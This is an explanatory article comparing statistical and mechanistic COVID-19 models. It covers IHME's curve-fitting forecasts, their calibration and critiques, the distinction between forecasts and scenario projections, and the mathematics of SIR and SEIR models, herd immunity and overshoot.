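# Statistical and mechanistic models of COVID-19: what each could and could not tell policymakers

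## Two kinds of epidemic model and the data of 2020

An epidemic model is a calculation that estimates how far an infection has spread through a population, or how it may spread next. In the first year of COVID-19, governments used two broad kinds. A statistical model finds a pattern in past data and extends it. A mechanistic model simulates people catching the infection, recovering and becoming immune.

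In March 2020 governments had to decide how many hospital beds to prepare and whether to close schools and businesses, and soon afterwards when to reopen them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* gives the British timeline. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated. On 16 March the government advised household quarantine and social distancing, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown that none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for ending.

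Sir Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser in 2020, told the Covid inquiry that in February of that year precise numbers of intensive-care beds were hard to get and the health service was already running at nearly full capacity (summarised in NHS Providers' *Covid 19 public inquiry module 2 week 6*). In the United States, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021), everyone from national leaders to local officials wanted models that could show how bad the epidemic would get and how quickly. The country had no established testing protocols at the time.

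### What the data recorded

Officials could not count infections directly. They had confirmed cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

Confirmed cases are mostly people who felt ill, sought a test or medical care, and tested positive. The count therefore depends on how many tests a country has and who can get one. In *Wrong but Useful*, a guide to COVID-19 models in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) warned that the confirmed share of infections varied by place and over time. A rise in cases could mean more infection or only more testing. Holmdahl and Buckee considered hospital admissions and deaths more reliable, though these counts could also miss some of the disease, and modellers still had to assume how they related to infections in the community.

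Admissions and deaths also lag behind infections. A person infected today may need a hospital bed only after a week or more, and those who die usually do so later still. SPI-M-O, the panel of modellers advising the UK government, warned during the pandemic that its estimates could not yet fully reflect changes in transmission over the previous two to three weeks, in a statement the inquiry has since released (SPI-M-O, 2025). That period included the measures ministers had just announced and wanted to assess.

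Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, calculated how much these counts can differ. They started with one infected person and used plausible values for early COVID-19. After six weeks of growth, they estimated about 54,000 new infections a day, 4,100 reported cases, 120 hospital admissions and 6 deaths. An official watching only the deaths would have seen almost no sign of the outbreak. The 95% range for infections was 12,000 to 653,000, so even a modeller who knew the disease fairly well could not have said how large the hidden epidemic was.

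Two ratios relate the number of infections to reported cases and to deaths. The *ascertainment rate* is the share of infections that appear in the official case count. The *infection fatality rate* (IFR) is the share of all infected people, counted or not, who die. If 1,000 people catch the virus, 100 of them test positive and 5 die, the ascertainment rate is 10% and the IFR is 0.5%. Dividing deaths by confirmed cases would give 5%, ten times the IFR.

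### Reproduction numbers and growth rates

The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and behaviour is normal. Early estimates for different countries ranged from 2.0 to 6.5, according to *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*. The *effective reproduction number*, Rt, is the same average at a given moment, given the immunity and behaviour at that time. Infections rise when Rt is above one and fall when it is below one.

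Rt does not measure how fast a disease spreads. If two diseases both have an Rt of 2, one that passes from person to person in three days will spread much faster than one that takes ten. The *growth rate* measures this speed as the proportional change per day in infections, cases or deaths. British officials published the two figures together. The announcement *Government publishes changes to growth rates and R value* put the UK's R at 0.8 to 0.9 and its growth rate at between -1% and -4%, which meant that new infections were falling by 1% to 4% a day.

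Modellers cannot observe Rt directly. They infer it from cases, admissions and deaths, so delays and gaps in those data affect their estimates. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* explains that Rt reflects both the immunity in a population and changes in how people mix. A fall from 2 to 0.9 might come from either, and policymakers would want to know which, but they cannot determine this from Rt alone.

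### Statistical, mechanistic and hybrid models

The simplest statistical model is a straight line. *Fitting to the UK COVID-19 outbreak* plots London's daily hospital admissions in spring 2020 on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth looks straight, and fits a line to each phase. Before lockdown, admissions grew at a rate of 0.21 a day, doubling every 3.4 days. They fell at 0.06 a day during the strict lockdown and at 0.02 after the partial relaxation of 11 May. Extending a line gives a forecast. Extending the first by a fortnight multiplies daily admissions about eighteenfold, which was a fair warning of what unchecked growth would do. But the line includes nothing about contacts or immunity, so it can't predict when the trend will change. The first model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, was a more elaborate statistical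 model that took the shape of its curve from outbreaks in China and Italy.

A mechanistic model represents the process that produces the data. The common SEIR design moves people between four states: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed by recovery or death. If each case infects two others when everyone in a town is susceptible, each will infect only one once half the town is immune. New infections then stop growing, so the model produces a peak without the modeller having to specify one. The modeller can also estimate the effect of a closure before it happens by reducing the number of contacts and running the model again. Imperial College London's March 2020 model was mechanistic.

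A *hybrid model* keeps some transmission mechanism and estimates the rest statistically. The IHME model became one in May 2020, when researchers added an SEIR component, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing published that year by the audit office of the US Congress. The new version inferred an infection rate from deaths and then ran the simulation forward.

Both traditions are old. In 1840 the English statistician William Farr looked for a numerical rule in the course of a smallpox epidemic. An 1841 review of the *Second Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths, and Marriages* reproduces his calculation for London. Farr averaged the deaths in neighbouring quarters and got 1103, 959, 611, 240 and 91. He then made the rate of decrease grow by a factor of 1.39 each quarter, which gave 1103, 967, 611, 278 and 91. He left the cause of the pattern open. John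 Brownlee showed in 1907 that Farr's rule amounts to a bell curve, according to *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2021).

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, modelled a mechanism in which infection passes by contact and recovery or death removes the sick. They showed that such an epidemic can die out while many people are still susceptible. Their equations also closely matched a curve of plague deaths in Bombay, even though the mechanism was wrong for that epidemic. Olson and Reluga (2024), in *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, point out that most of those victims caught plague from rodents through fleas, in a cycle that returned with the seasons.

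### Forecasts and scenario projections

A *forecast* predicts what will happen, while a *scenario projection* predicts what would happen if stated conditions held, whether or not they are likely. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, call forecasts unconditional predictions and scenario projections conditional ones. Both involve assumptions about, say, how many people will stay at home. A forecaster includes the uncertainty about that in a single range, while a scenario modeller chooses a few possibilities and reports the results for each separately.

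A hospital manager wants the forecast because they have to staff wards for the next two weeks. They have no say over whether schools close, so a possible closure is one more source of uncertainty. Brouwer and colleagues calculated a useful forecast for this purpose. They used four weeks of Michigan data up to 1 November 2020 to estimate about 400 hospital admissions a day two weeks later, with a 95% range of 230 to 740. The range matters as much as the central figure, since a manager may prefer to staff for 740.

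A minister deciding on closures cannot use a forecast like that, because it already includes a guess about what the minister will do. The minister needs at least two projections that vary only the policy, because the useful quantity is the difference between them. Runge and colleagues note that a factor's role can depend on the audience, so a vaccination recommendation is a decision for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention but an uncertainty for a hospital.

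The line between scenarios and forecasts is not sharp. Runge and colleagues point out that modellers can combine scenarios into a forecast if they cover the important possibilities and give every scenario a probability. Brouwer and colleagues call even their two-week Michigan calculation a "status quo" scenario, because it assumes that recent growth continues. In *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the report of a modelling workshop, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College complains that people lump all these products together as "forecasts".

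The confusion affects how people judge models afterwards. Imperial projected more than 2 million American deaths by October 2020 without any intervention. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* describes how the epidemic departed from the worst case after governments acted. GAO concluded that the figure was no longer useful as a prediction, because the scenario did not occur, but that it had helped to show the benefit of acting early. The lower death toll doesn't show whether the projection was right or wrong, since nobody observed the United States without any intervention.

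### Holmdahl and Buckee's division of labour

In May 2020 Holmdahl and Buckee, epidemiologists at Harvard, proposed using statistical models for forecasts of a few weeks, which policymakers need for allocating resources, and mechanistic models for longer horizons and "what if" questions. They reasoned that a model that leaves out transmission has no basis for predicting when infections will peak, foreseeing a second wave or judging an intervention. A mechanistic model includes the feedback by which infections cause more infections, and its users can change the assumptions about immunity or contact and see how the results change.

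They also gave readers five questions to put to any model:

1. What is its purpose, and how far ahead does it look?
2. What are its basic assumptions, for example about immunity, contacts and transmission by people without symptoms?
3. How do the modellers display uncertainty? A statistical forecast should become less certain the further it reaches. A mechanistic study should list the range of each parameter, and the reader should check that the ranges make sense.
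4. If the modellers fitted it to data, which data did they use?
5. Is it a general model or one for a particular place, and does its scale suit the question?

The third question was the hardest to answer from a published chart. Holmdahl and Buckee observed that modellers usually present only one kind of uncertainty, such as the effect of varying a single parameter, and seldom address the possibility that the model's structure is wrong. Three unknowns were a particular problem for mechanistic models: how well infection protected people afterwards, how much transmission came from people with few or no symptoms, and how often people would meet during and after restrictions. The second could change when the peak was expected. The peak was probably still far off if symptomless infection was rare, but the epidemic might be further along than it appeared from the case count if such infection was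 common and left people immune.

Holmdahl and Buckee based this division of labour on how the models work, and did not compare forecasting records to support it. The division also combines two distinctions, one about how a model is built and one about what people use it for. They acknowledged that mechanistic models can make forecasts. Brouwer and colleagues were blunter in 2025, calling mechanistic models "notoriously poor at forecasting" but excellent for scenarios. We need evidence from after May 2020 to judge whether statistical models do better over a few weeks and whether mechanistic projections deserve trust over several months.

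Modellers' practice followed the proposal only in part. Bagaforo, Dupas and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024*, found 98 published studies that applied 105 models to Belgium, alone or among other countries. They class curve fitting as mathematical rather than statistical. With the curve-fitting models moved across, their table gives 56 statistical models, 45 mechanistic ones and 4 ensembles, which combine the output of several models. Their text puts the mechanistic total at 49, but the percentage beside it, 42.86%, matches 45. The same regrouping shows what each kind was for, and one model can appear in several rows:

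| Purpose | Statistical | Mechanistic | Ensemble | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast or scenario, under one month | 14 | 6 | 1 | 21 |
| Forecast or scenario, one month or longer | 6 | 17 | 1 | 24 |
| Effect of restrictions and other non-drug measures | 16 | 23 | 0 | 39 |
| Estimates of quantities such as Rt | 31 | 27 | 3 | 61 |

These are counts of publications, so a model adapted for several papers appears several times, and the counts don't measure accuracy. The Belgian studies divide by time horizon much as Holmdahl and Buckee advised. Mechanistic models were also much more likely to represent behaviour. Of the 45 mechanistic models, 35 did so, compared with 13 of the 56 statistical ones. The studies matched Holmdahl and Buckee's advice less closely on the effect of restrictions. They thought purely statistical models were generally unsuited to that question, but 16 of the 39 models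 that addressed it were statistical.

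## Forecasting deaths and hospital demand by fitting a curve

IHME's first model began as a planning tool for hospitals. According to the press release that introduced it on 26 March, *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020), the University of Washington's medical school, other US hospital systems and state governments wanted to know when COVID-19 would overwhelm their ability to care for patients. IHME responded with a daily forecast of deaths and of the need for beds and ventilators in every state over the next four months.

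Within days, Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's coronavirus task force, used the forecast to help persuade President Trump to recommend social distancing until at least 30 April, as Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) reported.

### Why the researchers chose deaths and a curve

IHME's researchers distrusted the SIR models of the time. Most assumed that people mix at random and, with early estimates of R0, implied that 25% to 70% of the population would eventually catch the virus and that millions of Americans would die. In Wuhan, however, new infections had fallen to one or fewer a day by 15 March, and confirmed infections came to less than 0.5% of the population. The researchers concluded that a model that left out closures and people's own caution would overstate the need for beds.

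*Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* (Findl and Suárez, 2021) quotes an interview in which Christopher Murray, IHME's director, complained that Imperial College and others were "essentially assuming that people are going to live their lives". This is a fair description of a projection without any intervention, but a poor objection to SIR models in general, since their users can also lower the contact rate. The paper also reports a better reason for fitting a curve. IHME's team thought that a mechanistic model built so early would have to borrow its assumptions from other viruses, whereas a fitted curve could use the observed course of COVID-19.

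The researchers fitted the curve to deaths because scarce and uneven testing made case counts unreliable. They also expected hospital use to follow deaths closely, because the risk of severe illness at each age was fairly predictable.

### The formula

The model describes the cumulative death rate in one place with an S-shaped curve:

D(t) = (p/2) × (1 + erf(α(t − β)))

Here t is the number of days since deaths passed 0.31 per million people, which is about three deaths in a state of 10 million. The standard error function, erf, climbs from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 in the middle. D therefore starts near zero, reaches half of p on day β and levels off at p.

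The parameter p is the final death toll relative to population, β is the day on which daily deaths peak, and α sets how sharply the epidemic rises and falls. *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey* (Acar, Er and colleagues, 2021), which adapted the formula to Turkish case counts, describes α as proportional to the inverse of the bell curve's standard deviation, so a larger α gives a narrower wave.

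IHME's researchers tried other S-shaped functions and found that they fitted less well. But in late March most states' data covered only the bottom of the S, where many curves with very different values of p look almost the same. The researchers therefore needed information from elsewhere to estimate p.

### What the model took from Wuhan

It came from Wuhan, the only place whose first wave had run from beginning to end. The researchers assumed that the timing of closures explained much of the difference between places. They counted the days after a place reached the death threshold, weighting each day by how many of four measures were in force: school closures, closures of non-essential businesses, stay-at-home orders and severe travel limits. A day with no measures counted as 1, a day with one as 0.67, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero. A state that spent six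 days with no measures, three with one and two with two would score about nine. The researchers acknowledged that the weights were arbitrary.

They added the length of time that deaths kept growing in Wuhan after its lockdown, then rescaled the result so that Wuhan scored 1. The score changed the final toll p in one version of the model and the timing of the peak β in another. They took the size of the effect mainly from Wuhan and combined the two versions.

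A state's forecast followed its own deaths for the first few days, then relied increasingly on the relationship from Wuhan. The researchers also assumed that every state without full closures would adopt them within a week and that all states would keep them in place. Abraham Flaxman of IHME told Nautilus, "We are assuming it will happen here in much the same way." Edward Kaplan, who models epidemics at Yale, replied that this assumption scared him because no American restrictions were as severe as Wuhan's.

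### From deaths to beds and ventilators

The second stage of the model estimated hospital demand from the simulated deaths. It assigned each death an age and placed the hospital admission 10 days earlier, or 8 days earlier for people aged 75 and over. It then added the patients who would survive, using the ratio of admissions to deaths at each age in Italy, China and the United States. The model assumed that about a quarter of patients would need intensive care, because 122 of 509 recorded American admissions had needed it. It assumed that 54% of those in intensive care would need ventilators, a share taken from two Chinese studies with 104 patients in total.

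Lengths of stay then determined how many beds were full on a given day. If 100 people enter intensive care every day, they fill 800 beds when each stays 8 days and 1,300 when each stays 13. The March model used 8 days. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (IHME COVID-19 health service utilization forecasting team, 2020) reports that by April IHME had better data and used 13. IHME also raised its assumed share of intensive care patients on ventilators from 54% to 85%.

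On 26 March the model predicted a peak shortage of 64,175 hospital beds (95% interval 7,977 to 251,059) and 17,380 intensive-care beds (2,432 to 57,955). At the end of March, Nautilus reported a predicted shortage of 33,440 intensive-care beds. IHME (2020) halved this to 16,323 on 5 April, although its forecast of deaths was almost the same as on 26 March. The institute attributed the lower hospital needs to much larger datasets on how American hospitals treated COVID-19 patients.

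A shortage is also the difference between demand and spare capacity, so a change in demand produces a larger percentage change in the shortage. The mid-April forecast of deaths was 26% lower than the March one, but the forecast shortage of ordinary beds was 86% lower, at 9,079. A hospital system that ordered beds based on the first forecast would have ordered about seven times as many as one that waited three weeks.

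Hawaii shows how averages from other places could mislead a state. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* (Lee, Do and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hawaii had too few deaths to calculate its own ratio of admissions to deaths, so IHME used a weighted average from seven harder-hit places. Its model forecast a surge that would overwhelm the islands' hospitals, and officials were considering an expensive conversion of the state's convention center. A local team then ran a simple SEIR model with Hawaiian figures, including a lower Rt because of early restrictions on air and sea travel, and projected no surge in that period. The state left the convention center alone, and the surge did not come. Some of the paper's writers had advised on that decision, so this is a participants' account, but the local model did use information about Hawaii that the national one lacked.

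### What a bell curve imposes

The slope of the S-curve gives deaths per day, and it is a symmetric bell:

d(t) = (pα/√π) × exp(−α²(t − β)²)

The growth rate of daily deaths is then −2α²(t − β), a straight line that falls by the same amount each day and crosses zero at the peak. Two readings of the growth rate determine this line. Together with the number of deaths on any one day, they determine the whole curve of daily deaths.

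Suppose a state has 100 deaths on day 0, when daily deaths are growing at a continuous rate of 20% a day, and that growth has slowed to 10% a day by day 10. If the rate keeps falling by one percentage point a day, it reaches zero on day 20. Daily deaths then peak at about 740, and the total for the wave is about 18,500.

Suppose the second reading was 12% instead of 10%. The peak moves to day 25, at about 1,220 deaths a day, and the total rises to about 34,000. If the reading was 8%, the total is about 12,000. Yet on day 10 the three curves are close together, at roughly 410, 450 and 500 deaths a day, and one late batch of death certificates could account for the gap. If growth had not slowed at all by day 10, the formula would give no peak, and the forecaster would have to take one from other data. This is why the Wuhan data mattered so much for states early in their epidemics.

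The formula also determines how deaths fall after the peak. In the first example they fall by 10% a day on day 30 and by 20% a day on day 40, and they drop below 10 a day on day 49. There was no reason to expect real epidemics to decline faster and faster. London's hospital admissions had grown at 21% a day before lockdown and fell at only 6% a day during it. If deaths in the example fell at a steady 6% a day from the same peak, they would stay above 10 a day until about day 92, and a third more people would die after the peak than the bell curve predicts.

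Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington with no connection to IHME, explained the problem of symmetry to Quartz in April 2020. He did not think it was wrong to model that situation, but he wished IHME had been clearer about the limits. Theo Vos of IHME partly agreed and told Quartz to watch for a longer tail than the function predicts.

### The forecasts and the deaths that followed

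IHME revised its forecast every few days. The early-April figures below come from an IHME note reprinted by the local news site Manchester Ink Link, the interval for 4 May comes from GeekWire, and the other figures come from IHME's own publications.

| Release | Forecast of US deaths in the first wave | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| Early April | 93,531 | 39,966 to 177,866 |
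| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 |
| 4 May (new hybrid model) | nearly 135,000 | 95,092 to 242,890 |

The first forecast predicted the peak well. It projected that daily deaths would pass 2,300 by the second week of April, and IHME (2020) later put the peak at 2,481 on 15 April, excluding presumed earlier deaths that New York City had just added. Vos doubted that the whole country had peaked by then, since the national curve mostly reflected New York, but hospital managers were still right to prepare for mid-April.

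The forecast got the decline in deaths wrong. IHME had expected fewer than 10 deaths a day nationwide by the first week of June. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder, 2021) puts the US death toll at about 107,000 by the end of May. GeekWire gives just over 68,000 for 4 May, so an average of some 1,400 people a day died during the month when the curve had deaths fading out. IHME's last forecast before it changed models was 72,433 deaths by early August. A few days later, the count was already within about 4,500 of that total, with three months to go.

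The wide intervals offer a partial defence. Both the March and 17 April intervals included the figure of 107,000, although they covered the whole wave, which continued after May. But few people quoted the intervals. The figure of 60,000 partly shaped the Trump administration's response, according to a Politico investigation summarised in KFF Health News' *Administration Latched Onto Model That Predicted Far Rosier Outbreak Outcome* (2020).

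On 17 April, IHME tried to correct the shape of its curve. For places with at least 18 days of data, it replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 bell curves, with peaks two days apart, from 12 days before the estimated peak to 12 days after it. This allowed a flat top and a slower decline, which Spain's deaths had already shown. To estimate the effect of distancing, IHME had added seven European regions to Wuhan by 5 April, and it now used 13 places that had passed their peaks.

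The national forecast published with this update fell from 68,841 deaths to 60,308, although Findl and Suárez credit the update with higher and more accurate forecasts. IHME attributed the cut partly to mobile-phone data, which suggested that people in some states, especially in the South, had reduced their movements earlier than the model had assumed. The model's thirteen bell curves also could not produce a long tail, because the last one peaked only 12 days after the estimated peak, and from then on the decline had to steepen again.

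### Testing the next-day intervals

A forecast of the August total takes months to check, but the model also forecast each state's deaths for the following day. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared those next-day forecasts with the counts from Johns Hopkins University. It treated the model as a black box and measured how often the actual number fell inside the 95% prediction interval. If the intervals were well calibrated, this would happen in about 95% of states.

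| Day forecast | States inside the interval | Deaths below it | Deaths above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 8 April | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 April | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

Between 30 March and 2 April, only 24% to 49% of states had counts inside the predicted range. The model was mostly too high on 30 March and mostly too low on 31 March, which suggests that day-to-day noise in the counts caused much of the error. Newer data did not improve the forecasts for 1 April. The predicted range captured the count in 43% of states three days ahead, 37% two days ahead and 24% one day ahead.

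The intervals were too narrow partly because IHME fitted its curve to cumulative deaths, and each day's total includes all earlier deaths. If a state reports 50 deaths too many on Monday, the totals for Tuesday and Wednesday are also 50 too high. The method treated these as separate errors, so its intervals reflected more evidence than there was. Acar and colleagues identify this fault, as do Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Modellers at the University of Texas avoided it by fitting daily deaths instead.

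Coverage rose in April, but Marchant and colleagues found that the intervals had become much wider relative to the forecast peaks. The central forecasts had not improved, and on 4 and 13 April their errors were larger than before. Intervals wide enough to capture every state, as on 17 April, are probably too wide to help someone decide how many nurses to call in. A major revision in early May, around the time IHME moved to its hybrid model, narrowed the intervals again. Coverage fell to 45%, whereas an April version had captured 88% of states when forecasting the same day from further ahead. This time, most of the forecasts that missed were too high.

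### The case against the model

On 14 April the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published *Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020), a short critique by three researchers from Berkeley and two London universities, one of them Imperial. *Caution Warranted* agreed with IHME that hospitals might run out of beds and that stay-at-home orders should continue. But it objected that the projections came from "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis", and that their apparent precision was seductive when everyone was desperate to know what would happen.

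They compared the method to Farr's, which also assumed a bell-shaped curve, and warned that an epidemic can depart from that shape once restrictions end. They doubted that distancing would work equally well everywhere. After only 17 deaths, China had imposed stricter measures than other countries, and South Korea had used mass testing to isolate cases early. So the places that controlled their outbreaks first were a poor guide to places where control might fail.

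They also trusted death counts less than IHME did. Italy counted only hospital deaths, and in Bergamo the number of unusual deaths was several times the official COVID-19 figure. A constant undercount would not change the shape of the curve, but reporting delays make early growth look slower than it is, and the model based its projections on early growth.

Jewell and colleagues thought readers also misunderstood the upper limits. The model implied that fewer than 5% of people would be infected. Wider spread would cause more deaths than the upper limit, so that limit was not a worst case. The forecasts were also unstable. Between 27 and 30 March, the central forecast for New York rose from 10,243 deaths to 15,546. By 22 June the state had 31,125 deaths, according to Findl and Suárez, more than the upper limit of either forecast.

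Jewell and colleagues concluded that the model might be reliable only for short-term projections. Even that overrated the first version, given the next-day results from the same weeks. Their criticism of the bell shape has held up better, because the error in May was the one they had described.

### Forecast or projection?

Schroeder, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, thinks that most critics misread the model. The early-April version assumed strict stay-at-home orders, closed schools and businesses, and severe travel limits in every state until 30 May. Schroeder argues that it should be read as a conditional projection, or scenario projection, of what would happen under those measures. If so, 107,000 deaths do not refute the figure of 60,000, because much of the country never had such a lockdown.

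The documents give this reading some support. The heading on IHME's website was "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and the first paper's question was also conditional. The researchers explained many of their inputs in detail but never argued that all the states would close. Schroeder also finds the conditional figure plausible. Germany has about a quarter of the US population and had 9,000 deaths in its first wave, equivalent to around 36,000 in a country the size of the US. But Germany also tested far more widely, so distancing may not explain all of its low death toll.

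If Schroeder is right, the public misread the number, which was a best case that the country was choosing not to pursue. Taken at face value, the model would imply that this choice led to about 47,000 deaths by the end of May. The White House would also have misused the model by citing it to support a shorter and looser extension of distancing than the model assumed.

The main evidence on the other side is IHME's own statements, some of which Schroeder acknowledges. Murray answered critics with "We were willing to make a forecast" and said he was surprised that most states had not adopted the measures. In its FAQ, IHME wrote of forecasting and of helping hospitals prepare for the coming weeks. Members of the IHME team wrote in Think Global Health that they expected the worst overload in the first two weeks of April, and in the same article they described people ignoring Louisiana's stay-at-home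 order. In the April paper, the forecasting team wrote that planners need "forecasts of the most likely trajectory" and offered the model to provide them.

By mid-April it was hard to tell which policies IHME's death forecast depended on. In its release of 17 April, IHME announced that the model "no longer assumes any future changes in social distancing mandates", and Murray compared the work to forecasting the weather and the economy. But the IHME forecasting team's paper, posted on 26 April, still assumed that places without closures would adopt them within three weeks. Both documents give the same total, 60,308 deaths.

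Schroeder's defence is logically sound about the long-range totals, at least for the version he discusses, but it doesn't apply to the next-day intervals. Most people who died on 1 April had caught the virus weeks earlier, so nothing a governor did or failed to do after the forecast could have affected whether that day's deaths fell inside the interval. If we accept the defence, the 60,000 figure is also as untested as Imperial's projection for a country that took no action.

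### Descriptive understanding

Findl and Suárez use the same model to ask whether a curve without a mechanism can help anyone understand an epidemic. They propose "descriptive understanding", which is weaker than the explanatory understanding that many philosophers consider the only kind. A scientific community has it when its model predicts how a phenomenon will develop and rests on observed regularities that make those predictions plausible, even if the model does not show why the regularities hold. Findl and Suárez compare this to Kepler's laws, which describe how the planets move without giving a cause.

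On their account, understanding comes from revising the model. IHME's researchers had assumed that similar measures would have similar effects everywhere, and that death curves would be symmetric, as in Wuhan. The way the forecasts failed showed which assumption was wrong. By mid-April the researchers had learned that the symmetric curve was particular to Wuhan and that deaths elsewhere declined slowly, though nobody could yet explain why.

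One objection is that this is very shallow, since someone can know that Spain's curve has a long tail without knowing why. Findl and Suárez reply that researchers on a new disease often have nothing better, and that clinical surgeons often prefer descriptive models for predicting complications. Their reply is reasonable up to a point. A hospital manager can plan with a good description, but a minister who wants to shorten the tail needs to know what causes it.

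Their argument also conflicts with Schroeder's. They maintain that the model contains no counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would happen if conditions were different. In their view, the beliefs about distancing justified the choice of method but were not part of the model. If so, the model could not have produced the conditional projection that Schroeder credits it with. They seem to go too far, because the date of the closures was an input to the equations, and entering a later date would move the peak or raise the projected death toll. The model could therefore estimate the effect of closing a week later, although in March that estimate was based almost entirely on data from one city.

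### What the curve leaves out

The formula allows only one peak in daily deaths and caps cumulative deaths at p, so it cannot produce a second wave. The 13-bell version could stretch the first wave by a couple of weeks, but a new rise in July would have needed a new curve, fitted after the rise began. IHME described its totals as covering only the first wave, but many people quoted them without that qualification.

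The curve also does not include infections. A state with 5,000 deaths may have had 500,000 infections if the IFR was 1%, or a million if it was 0.5%, but the curve and its forecast would be the same. A governor considering reopening would want to know which was true, because the number of past infections determines how many people could still catch the virus. IHME estimated infections by working backwards from deaths, but this required assuming an IFR, and the estimate did not affect the curve.

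The model could estimate a policy's effect only if some place had already tried the policy and its deaths showed the effect. In March and April 2020, the only such policies were closures. Hardly anywhere had reopened, so there was no death curve from which to estimate the effect of reopening. Even so, on 17 April IHME published dates on which states might begin to relax restrictions, starting with Vermont, West Virginia, Montana and Hawaii on 4 May. It chose the dates on which estimated infections would fall below one per million people, and made relaxation conditional on widespread testing, contact tracing and limits on large gatherings. IHME added to the forecast an assumption that those measures would keep the virus under control. Bergstrom told Quartz that this worried him because nobody knew whether such control was feasible in the West.

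## Simulating infection and recovery with an SIR-type model

An SIR model divides a population into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and removed (R) people, and calculates how many move from one group to the next each day. It therefore tracks how many people can still catch the virus, whereas IHME's first model described deaths without tracking this number.

### The equations

If S, I and R are shares of the population that add up to 1, the model consists of three equations:

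dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The left-hand sides are the daily rates at which the three shares change. The term βSI is the rate of new infections. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, explain β as the number of potentially infectious contacts a person has each day multiplied by the probability that such a contact transmits the virus. Multiplying β by I counts only the contacts of infectious people, and multiplying by S keeps only those with people who can still catch the virus.

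The term γI is the rate at which people stop being infectious. The recovery rate γ is one divided by the average infectious period. If people are infectious for five days on average, γ is 0.2 per day.

Suppose β is 0.48 and γ is 0.2 in a town of 100,000 with 1,000 infectious people. While almost everyone is susceptible, those 1,000 people infect about 480 others a day and about 200 of the 1,000 stop being infectious, so the infectious group grows by about 280 a day. When only half the town is still susceptible, 1,000 infectious people infect 240 others a day.

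The SEIR model adds the exposed state, E:

dS/dt = −βSI

dE/dt = βSI − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here σ is one divided by the average latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The extra state delays each round of transmission, so the epidemic grows more slowly, but the same number of people catch the virus in the end. Carlsson and colleagues found that an SIR model with slightly adjusted parameters can reproduce an SEIR curve almost exactly. In their example, the two R0 values differed by 1% and the final totals by less than 1.5%.

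### Threshold, final size and overshoot

When everyone is susceptible, one case infects β people a day for an average of 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. In the example this is 0.48 × 5 = 2.4, the value Imperial's modellers assumed in their report of 16 March 2020.

As the epidemic spreads, Rt falls to R0 × S. The infectious group stops growing when this product reaches one, which happens when S = 1/R0. The share of people who are no longer susceptible at that point is the *herd immunity threshold*:

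threshold = 1 − 1/R0

For an R0 of 2.4 the threshold is 58%. Once the town reaches it, each case infects fewer than one other person on average, even if everyone behaves normally. But the epidemic continues because in this model about 22% of the town, or 22,000 people, are infectious at the peak. They and the people they infect pass the virus on to nearly 30,000 more before the epidemic ends. Modellers call these extra infections the *overshoot*.

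The total comes from dividing the first SIR equation by the third, which gives dS/dR = −R0·S. If almost everyone was susceptible at the start, the solution is S = exp(−R0·R). Nobody is infectious at the end, so R is then the share of people who ever caught the virus, z, and S is 1 − z. This gives the final-size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

Since z appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. With an R0 of 2.4, putting 0.88 on the right gives 0.879 on the left, so the final size is about 88%. The other 12% escape infection because the number of infectious people falls to zero before the virus reaches them.

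*Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* proves that the overshoot cannot exceed 29.8% of the population. The overshoot is largest at an R0 of 2.15, so an epidemic with an R0 of 2.4 comes close to the maximum.

A population can avoid the overshoot if it reaches the threshold slowly. If the town cut its contacts by 37% from the start, each case would infect 1.5 people instead of 2.4, and by the final-size equation 58% of the town would eventually be infected. The town could then return to normal without a second wave, and 30,000 fewer people would have been infected. A larger cut would prevent more infections at first but leave the town below the threshold, so infections would rise again once contacts returned to normal.

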